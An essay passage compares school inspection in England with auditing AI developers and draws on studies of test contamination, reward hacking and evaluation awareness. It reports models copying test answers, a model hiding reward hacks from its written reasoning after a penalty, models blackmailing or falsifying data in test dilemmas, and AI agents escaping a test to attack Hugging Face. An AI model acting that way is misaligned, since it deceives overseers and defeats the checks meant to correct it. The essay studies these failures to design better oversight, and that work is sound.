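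OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the company withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it.

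The 80.3% score is itself suspicious. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro judged 34.1% of its tasks broken, including 9.4% of all tasks where the main problem was that the tests were too lax, so an incomplete fix could pass. A model that passed all of those and every sound task would score only about 75%, so the best models must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered unfair, through good guesses, memory or copying.

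Some AI models have copied test answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models took existing solutions from the projects' change histories, much as a pupil might find the mark scheme in the exam hall. Epoch AI guards against this in its version of SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history and cutting off network access.

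### Training a model on cases like the test

It is hard to tell whether a school's better scores reflect more learning or better preparation for the test. Hussain had to follow pupils for three years to find out how much of their gain lasted. An AI developer can train several copies of a model in different ways and give them all a new test straight away.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this at Anthropic. The company had found in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different extra training and measured how often each misbehaved in three such dilemmas: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word.)

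| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

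The models in the last two rows have similar test scores, but one behaved better outside the test. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice did best in a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

Anthropic saw the same thing in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, even though the two models' blackmail results were too similar to tell them apart.

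The quality of the reasoning in the training data mattered more than its subject. The researchers had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. When they skipped that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. In other experiments, training on a combination of documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither kind of text was about blackmail.

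The nearest equivalent in schools is comparing a class drilled on past papers with one taught the subject. But pupils bring years of other experience to a new question, and even a class that has practised only past papers will have learned some maths, whereas the model drilled on near-copies of the test learned surprisingly little that carried over. Anthropic also writes the test, trains the model and marks the result, three jobs that English schools and exam boards keep separate.

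This is strong evidence that a model can improve on a safety test without improving much in general. It is weaker evidence that teaching reasons solves the problem, because the experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models and Anthropic's own audits, which cover a limited set of failures. The misleading score was a side effect of Anthropic trying to stop its models from blackmailing people, and its own researchers reported it, so this isn't evidence of an attempt to fool anyone.

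### The penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to look for problems such as reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score highly without doing the task as intended.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The model could then avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by not writing about them. According to Google's full report, quoted by Cheng, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

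Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, of which 11 were silent and 89 open, there would be 126 at the end, of which 46 were silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

In a similar Google run where the grading process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. So the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. The experiment was small and did not produce any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

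Something similar could happen in a school if inspectors lowered its grade for every bullying incident in its records. Staff might prevent some bullying, but they would also have a reason to record less of it. A deputy head who left an incident out would know it, though, and might later admit it to an inspector, whereas nothing in Google's results shows that the model meant to hide anything. Training favours whatever behaviour earns more reward, and in this case the model earned more by saying nothing. Google's staff did not intend this either, and Dragan and Popa cite the episode to show why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

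Developers may also discover late how far they can rely on such reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes while reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not yet exist.

### Models that recognise a test

Everyone in a school knows when inspectors are there, but a model has to work out that it is being tested, and models increasingly do. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked this evaluation awareness through part of o3's training, before any safety training. The model mentioned that it might be facing an alignment test in 2% of its attempts at such tests at the start and 20.6% by the end.

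This stage of o3's training was meant to make it more capable and did not include alignment tests. The researchers suggest that thinking about how an answer will be graded helps a model earn reward in many different tasks, so the habit may develop by itself. The model would then be drifting, like a school that slowly learns what inspectors reward, although the change may take a single training run instead of years.

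Safety training did not clearly stop o3 from reasoning about oversight and grading. In a test where the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts between the end of that earlier stage and the model's release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its suspicions down. Google's silent hacks are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In another test, where o3 faced an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

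Anthropic looks for awareness of being tested inside the model as well as in what it writes. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's latest system card reports that signs of this awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers can't correct for the effect without knowing whether it made the model look better or worse.

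Models can behave better when they notice a test. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* cites evidence from Anthropic that a Claude Opus model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. But the behaviour of DeepMind's own model, Gemini, depended on what it took the scenario to be. It behaved more ethically than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and less ethically when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a piece of fiction, sometimes because it apparently thought that blackmail was the clever solution. In one case it said it was facing a "classic AI ethics test" and falsified the data anyway.

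Google DeepMind acknowledges that these are correlations, and they come from three sets of invented scenarios. They still undermine the idea that a model will misbehave at least as much in real use as it does in a safety test. If a model misbehaves only because it thinks the victims are fictional, the test could overstate the danger.

The closest school parallel is a teacher who gives a safer, duller lesson when an inspector is watching, though that teacher knows the children are real. Much of what inspectors examine in a school, such as pupils' exercise books, can't react to them. A pupil doing fractions in March isn't usually trying to work out whether Ofsted will read the work in May. A model's work, however, can depend on whether the model recognises that it is being inspected.

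Such reasoning appears to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled staff conversations with Codex, its coding tool, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models and can't be compared directly with the o3 results. They also count only reasoning that a model wrote down, so the true rates could be higher.

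## Which differences between schools and AI developers matter most?

The two differences that most weaken the comparison between schools and AI developers are that AI changes much faster than schools and that its worst failures are too rare to show whether a grade was right. Most of the other differences also make inspection harder, but a few make it easier.

| Difference | State schools in England | Frontier AI developers | Effect on inspection |
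|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Exam results every summer | Worst harms rare or yet to happen | Harder |
| Pace | Slow change | Several major releases a year | Harder |
| Number | More than 20,000 | A handful | Harder to compare, easier to examine closely |
| Harm | Falls mainly on the school's pupils | Could fall on people anywhere | Different: mistakes cost more |
| Readers of the grade | Mainly parents | Customers, insurers, investors, staff, governments | Different |
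| Expertise and money | Many inspectors are experienced teachers, and schools don't choose them | Auditors compete with developers for staff, and developers may pay them | Harder |
| Secrecy | Mainly pupils' privacy | Model weights, security details, dangerous findings | Harder |
| Jurisdiction | One country | Many | Harder |
| Records, repeat tests, access | Partial records, no repeats, two-day visits | Near-complete records, cheap repeats, access all year | Easier |

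### Too few disasters to test a grade

Exam results give outsiders a partial check on Ofsted's grades. If a school with a strong achievement grade gets poor results three years running, people will ask whether the inspectors got it wrong. The worst harms people fear from AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are rare or have never happened, so a developer with weak safeguards could keep a good grade for years before anything contradicted it.

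Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. An inspector starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and the developer then goes five years without a catastrophe. A careful developer would do that 95% of the time and a careless one 77% of the time, so the inspector should be only 55% confident that this one is careful. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 70 years without a catastrophe.

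Smaller incidents happen more often than catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues draw on a lesson from aviation and other safety-critical industries that near misses often give early warning of later failures. But the number of incidents a developer reports also depends on how hard it looks for them, so the developer that reports the most may have the best monitoring. Small incidents may also have different causes from catastrophes.

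Other industries often got strict oversight only after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues recount that medicines had to pass a review before sale only after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was partly an exception, because industry leaders championed America's 1926 air safety law. They thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal standards. AI developers could have a similar motive, since one company's accident can damage trust in all of them.

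### Ten times the task length in a year

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would grow roughly tenfold between yearly audits and about ten-thousandfold over the four years between school inspections.

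The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% error in the current figure would put the yearly increase in time horizons between eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves are less certain. If METR's human timings were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

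Being able to complete tasks ten times as long does not make a model ten times as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily each time task length grew by the same factor, so recent gains on longer tasks probably reflect real improvement.

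AI progress on real work may be slower than forecasts on METR's scale suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared those forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. If Naam is right, what models can do at work would change less than tenfold between yearly audits. But even one doubling a year would mean a sixteenfold change over Ofsted's four-year cycle, and few schools change that much.

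Some audit findings would stay accurate for longer than others. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so about three would come out between yearly audits. They expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people discover new ways round its safeguards and developers change its design. Findings about security and monitoring systems should last longer, and those about who can approve or stop a release longest. This fits Brundage and colleagues' plan for occasional deep reviews of governance and much more frequent checks on models.

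### A handful of developers instead of 20,000 schools

Ofsted inspects enough schools for researchers to check whether its inspectors grade consistently. The finding that HMIs are harsher than contracted inspectors came from more than 35,000 inspections. In primary schools, HMIs gave one of the bottom two grades in 41% of inspections, compared with 32% for contracted inspectors. Even if Ofsted assigned inspectors at random, researchers would need about 450 inspections by each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. The latest AI Safety Index covers nine developers. If each were inspected once a year, it would take 100 years to collect those 900 inspections.

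The small number of AI developers also makes averages less useful as a standard. Ofsted can check whether a school's attendance is broadly in line with the national average. If inspectors compared each AI developer with the other eight, a careless company could pass because the others were just as careless.

Inspectors could examine AI developers far more closely than schools because there are far fewer of them. Inspecting 20,000 schools for two days every four years takes 10,000 days of visits a year. Spread over nine developers, that would be about 1,100 days each, enough to keep four inspection teams at every company on every working day.

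Research on other industries suggests that governments could do some of this work themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. They scored each industry on how severe and uncertain its risks were, how much checking cost, how sensitive the information was, and how far a few companies dominated the market. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, they collect evidence and judge it themselves. Private parties do most of the auditing of radio equipment, which usually does little harm and comes in too many varieties for officials to test them all.

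Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that involve examining a model's internals. They would leave simpler tests and reviews of company governance and security largely to private auditors under public oversight. AI looks more like nuclear power than radio equipment on most of their measures, although they consider the severity of its risks unsettled.

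Their study shows who audits each industry, but not which arrangement works best. Their reasoning would point to private auditors for schools, because schools are numerous and hold few dangerous secrets. England nevertheless uses a public inspectorate, so politics and history evidently matter too.

### The people at risk may never see the grade

A weak school mainly harms its own pupils. Their parents are the main readers of its grade, and some can respond to a poor one by choosing another school. A failed safeguard at an AI company could harm people who have never used its products, for instance if criminals used a model to attack a hospital's computers. Those people cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer developer.

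Grading errors could do much more harm in AI than in schools, which changes how cautious a grader should be. Ofsted has strong reasons to avoid errors in both directions, because an unfairly low grade can wreck a headteacher's career and an unfairly high one may leave several hundred children with poor teaching. If an AI developer's safety grade were unfairly low, the developer could lose a great deal of money, but an unfairly high grade could contribute to a catastrophe. Inspectors of AI developers would therefore have good reason to withhold a pass when the evidence is unclear.

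Readers of an AI rating want different things from it. A hospital buying an AI system may care most about patients' data, an investor about lawsuits, and an engineer looking for a job about whether managers listen to safety staff. Many of these readers can understand a long technical report, so a rating would not have to be as simple as one written for parents.

These readers' interests still leave some harms out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits could help insurers price AI risks that some now refuse to cover. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times that limit or a thousand times. Of the readers listed, only governments have the job of protecting people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

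### Who has the skills, and who pays?

Many Ofsted inspectors have taught or run schools, and that experience stays useful for years. AI auditors need much rarer skills, which go out of date faster and are ones developers will pay a lot for. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of staff for AI auditing. They call the estimate rough and base it on an industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so the number needed today could well be higher. Many of the staff would need technical skills. At the US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams.

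Private firms can offer higher salaries, but someone has to pay the firm. Schools don't choose or pay their inspectors, whereas a private AI auditor might depend on fees from only half a dozen possible clients. An auditor with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if it upset one and that client left. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of the danger of auditors earning most of their income from a few large clients.

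METR's work at Anthropic avoids part of this problem. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic doesn't pay for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to be there, whereas Ofsted can enter a school without the head's consent.

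### What can an inspector publish?

Ofsted has to protect pupils' privacy, but it can usually explain why a school got its grade. If an AI auditor found a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, publishing the details would help anyone who wanted to try it. The auditor also couldn't publish a model's weights or describe the weak points in a company's security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercial secrecy as another reason to withhold information, since details of computing power and training could help competitors.

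Outside evaluators are supposed to solve this by seeing the secret evidence and publishing their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early test of the idea. METR interviewed staff and studied internal data on training to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

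METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that the cuts had affected important evidence, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. This is much better than concealing the gaps, but outsiders still have to trust METR's conclusions.

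Parents can't read an Ofsted inspector's notes, but they can compare the report card with what their child says about school. The public has no such check on models that a developer uses only internally. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

### Inspecting a company in another country

A state school in Leeds can't move to Scotland to escape Ofsted, but an AI developer can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a third. It could also delay a release in a country with strict rules, and customers there might then blame their own government for the delay.

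The size of a country's market affects how much it can demand of AI developers. The European Union can threaten fines based on worldwide turnover because few developers want to lose their European customers. Britain's proposed inspection powers would cover companies abroad, but British officials would probably need help from the company or its home government to question staff in California.

Several countries could share one audit, so that developers wouldn't have to answer the same questions many times. The countries would first have to agree on a standard and on who may see the evidence, which is difficult when governments treat AI as a matter of national security. Developers also can't recall a model once they publish its weights, because anyone can keep a copy, and a bad grade in one country won't remove the copies in another. Brundage and colleagues therefore focus on developers that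 keep their weights private.

### Where AI developers are easier to inspect

An AI developer can record every test, every change to a model and most of what its models write and do. Auditors could use these logs to review past activity, whereas an Ofsted inspector can't watch lessons taught before the visit. IT之家 reports that METR read thousands of logs of this kind when it helped investigate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a runaway OpenAI model.

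AI can also help to read the records. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of the written reasoning of GPT-5, an OpenAI model. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But logs contain only what the developer records, and Google's experience with silent hacks shows that a model's written reasoning can leave out what an inspector most wants to know.

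Tests on models are also much easier to repeat than school inspections. Ofsted struggled to get pairs of inspectors into 24 schools, whereas two teams could each give identical copies of a model the same test 10,000 times. If the model never misbehaved in 10,000 attempts, its true failure rate on that test would probably be below 0.03%. But if people gave the model 10 million similar tasks a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures daily. The result could also mislead if the model recognised the test.

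Developing a good test takes far more work than running it again. To learn how long a task takes people, testers have to time them doing it, and timing two specialists on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. As models improve, testers need longer tasks, so developing a test takes even more work.

Inspectors can also stay at a developer all year, as examiners do at large banks. A school can send its most disruptive pupils on a trip during a two-day inspection but not for a whole year, and a developer would likewise struggle to hide its problems for that long from people who work in its offices and use its internal tools. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). However, evaluators who share an office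 with a company's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff do, a risk that Ofsted's inspectors hardly face in two days.

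## How should inspection of AI developers be designed to resist gaming?

Evaluators who spend years in a developer's offices may gradually lose their independence, and auditors who rely on the developer for income have a reason to please it from the start. Probably the best available evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from an experiment on audits of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit.

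### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could strip auditors of their licence for a false report, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. But plants chose their auditors and negotiated the price. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

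Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment with all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
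- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took surprise readings at some of these plants. They found that 59% broke the legal limit for soot and dust, while auditors had reported only 7%. The auditors had also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range where the engineers found only 19%.

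Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants on the new one, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms signing up. However, auditors on the new system still reported too many soot readings just below the limit.

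About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new system, a fall of 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of policies. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants on the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the gap to 0.11 standard deviations, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

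Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, probably because owners of plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

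Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, and they doubt that some would work alone. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take a higher fee and still misreport. But reported pollution jumped just as the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

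Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015, using software to assign auditors at random. 3ie, which supported the study, attributes the adoption to local conditions, such as court supervision of pollution control and a shared view, even among plants and auditors, that the old system was not working. AI developers have not shown a similar willingness to give up choosing their auditors.

Outside audits of AI still resemble Gujarat's old system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research showing that in many early "external" audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor and may have been able to block publication of bad results. The companies in the White House accord are also hiring their own auditors.

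A public body could instead assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers, which would be closest to what worked in Gujarat. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue. Insurers or business customers could also pay, though Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these options works.

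Money may be easier to find than auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialist organisations for testing frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. If only three firms were qualified, each developer would keep meeting the same auditors, and both sides would expect to meet again.

### Why are chimneys easier to check than AI models?

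Gujarat's back-checks worked because a second engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. Measuring the emissions did not change them. Managers could have run their plants more cleanly on audit days, since auditors under both systems scheduled visits in advance, but they had no warning of the back-checks.

AI safety has no standard unit of measurement and no agreed limit. A model may detect that it is being tested, and its developer may have updated it in the ten days before a back-check. Two auditors who use the same bad test can also agree and both be wrong.

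Back-checks, in which a second auditor repeats some of the first auditor's checks, should start with facts that are fairly easy to verify, such as whether a safeguard was on, whether the company ran the tests it promised before a release, and how many employees can copy the model's weights. For broader questions, such as whether a model is safe enough to release, a second auditor can show whether auditors agree but not whether they are right.

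### Surprise checks or continuous access?

Suppose a developer promises that a filter always blocks requests for help with biological weapons, but the filter is actually off on 20% of days. A check on one random day will find it off with probability 20%. The chance that *n* independent checks all miss the problem is 0.8 to the power *n*, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of catching it at least once. The last column shows how much harder a rarer fault is to catch:

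| Random surprise checks | Chance of catching a filter that is off on 20% of days | Chance if it is off on 1% of days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

These figures assume that the auditor picks each day independently and at random, that nobody at the company can switch the filter on before a check, and that a check always reveals whether the filter is on. If a check detects the fault only half the time, ten checks have a 65% chance of catching it instead of 89%. If the filter is off for weeks at a time, ten checks in the same week are little more useful than one.

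An announced visit may not reveal that a developer has been leaving a filter off, because someone can switch it on in seconds. The 22 hours' notice that English schools get is too short to improve teaching but would be ample time to switch on a filter. Even if ten surprise checks all find the filter on, it could still be off on as many as 26% of days (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

Continuous monitoring would close most of that gap, since software can record every minute whether the filter is on. But the company usually keeps the record, so auditors would still need surprise checks to verify it. Frequent access also disrupts work. Gomez and colleagues expect model audits to disrupt releases the most and governance reviews the least, which is a good reason to automate the frequent checks on models.

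Random checks are not always the best use of an inspector's time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator doubled its inspections at some plants but had to allocate the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When officials chose which plants to visit, they went to those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year and to half of all plants less than once a year. The paper estimates that inspections targeted this way cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

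Inspectors of AI developers might focus most of their checks on new models and on products with past problems. They should still choose some targets at random, because a developer that can predict the targets can neglect everything else.

Inspectors need to settle what they can access before something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices carrying out the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

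### Public standards and secret tests

Developers need to know what inspectors require. Outsiders cannot judge whether a secret standard, such as the classified threshold in the American government's testing framework, is strict enough. But if the test questions are public too, the answers can end up in a model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Exam boards avoid this by publishing the syllabus and keeping the paper secret until the exam.

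Brundage and colleagues suggest running tests in a secure environment where the developer can't watch, and having developers promise not to keep the questions or train on them. Auditors can also hide a unique marker in the test files. If a later model can reproduce the marker, it was probably trained on the test.

Keeping test questions secret stops outsiders from pointing out bad ones, and SWE-bench Verified contained many bad questions. Inspectors could retire and publish a third of their questions each year so that critics could judge the test's quality afterwards.

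Keeping test questions secret offers no protection if a developer tampers with the answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small prediction models. Seeing inside the model was decisive when the auditor had to work out whether the developer had reported the model's real response or substituted its response to a different input. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, more questions and more computing power helped more than inside access. Inspectors may therefore not need the most sensitive access for some purposes, though results from small models may not hold for large ones.

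### One grade, several or none?

England dropped its overall grade for schools partly because one word could not distinguish a fixable problem from general failure. Several grades give readers more information, but each is another chance for error. Inspectors could instead publish only a written account of their findings, which would be harder to game but harder to compare.

A trial in Pakistan tested a related choice, between formulas and human judgement. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, randomly assigned 234 private schools to one of three ways of setting teachers' pay rises: by pupils' test scores, by a manager's judgement, or at 5% for every teacher. Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by 0.09 standard deviations. But where pay depended on scores, teachers spent five times as much class time preparing for tests,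 and pupils' love of learning fell. Pay based on managers' judgement caused no such harm, although it had no clear effect in schools with the worst fifth of managers.

Those managers worked alongside the teachers they judged, so they knew more than a visiting inspector would. Even so, the trial is still a reason for inspectors of AI developers to use test results as evidence rather than convert them directly into a grade. They could judge a short list of minimum requirements as "met" or "not met" and publish a written finding on each. Readers could then compare developers without relying on fine distinctions that two auditors might not agree on.

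Public ratings can also put pressure on regulators. Officials in the Indian state of Maharashtra published ratings of one to five stars for a randomly chosen group of large factories. Early results reported by J-PAL suggest that rated factories were more likely to receive a legally enforceable notice from the regulator. Such notices don't guarantee cleaner air, but the results suggest that ratings can matter even when few customers read them.

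### How can staff speak freely?

Letters from former teachers proved a better guide to Holland Park School than what inspectors saw there. AI auditors should therefore send questionnaires directly to staff, choose interviewees from the full payroll, and hold the interviews without managers present.

Interviews alone will often miss a secret that few people know. If five of a company's 1,000 employees know about a hidden problem, 40 random interviews have an 18% chance of including any of them. A confidential reporting channel would let any of the five come forward. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers, which could help offset the risk to their careers. Rewards may also attract false or exaggerated reports, so auditors would have to check each tip and protect people who are wrongly accused.

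Outside researchers need protection as well. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites evidence that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A legal safe harbour would protect those who test in good faith and report dangerous flaws privately first. It is hard to write such a rule without also protecting someone who misuses a model and later calls it research.

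### Who checks the auditors?

A long waiting period before people can move between auditor and developer protects independence but leaves fewer experts available. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it, and that lead auditors should own no shares in the company.

Accountancy rules often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. Even an auditor that worked for all nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index, and no one else, would exceed the 10% threshold, because each company would supply 11% of its fees if they all paid equally. This is another argument for paying auditors from a central pool.

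Paired audits would show how much results depend on who does the work. The second team should gather its own evidence, since two people reading the same file will agree more often than two who investigate separately. If nine developers each faced ten requirements, pairing every audit would produce 90 comparisons a year. If the teams agreed on 81 of them, the estimated range for the true agreement rate would be about 82% to 95%, or wider if disagreements clustered at particular companies. Pairing every audit would roughly double the cost, so inspectors might repeat only a random third of the work each year.

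The second team should also avoid using the same AI tools as the company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that an auditor who relies on the same underlying model as the company is likely to share the model's blind spots. Suppose the company's AI reviewer and the auditor's each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both (0.1 × 0.1), but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do.

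### Reports, appeals and penalties

Some findings, such as a working method for getting past a safeguard, should go only to the government and the company. The public should at least learn which requirements the developer met, what the auditor examined and what kind of evidence was left out of the published version. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, the company could publish a summary and the auditor would state whether it was fair. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists a stronger option, a legal right for auditors to publish critical findings. That would stop companies from hiding bad results, but it would need an arbiter who could quickly decide whether publishing a detail would be dangerous or only embarrass the company.

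Developers need a way to challenge mistakes, because a wrong finding could drive away customers. They could correct factual errors in a draft report, add their objections to the final version and take remaining disputes to an arbitrator. A developer could use appeals to delay action, so any urgent safety restriction should stay in force until the arbitrator decides. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, because otherwise those with the most to hide would gain the most from refusing.

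The Gujarat results suggest that penalties should begin well before a violation becomes extreme. They could rise in steps:

1. The inspector publishes the finding and sets a deadline for fixing it.
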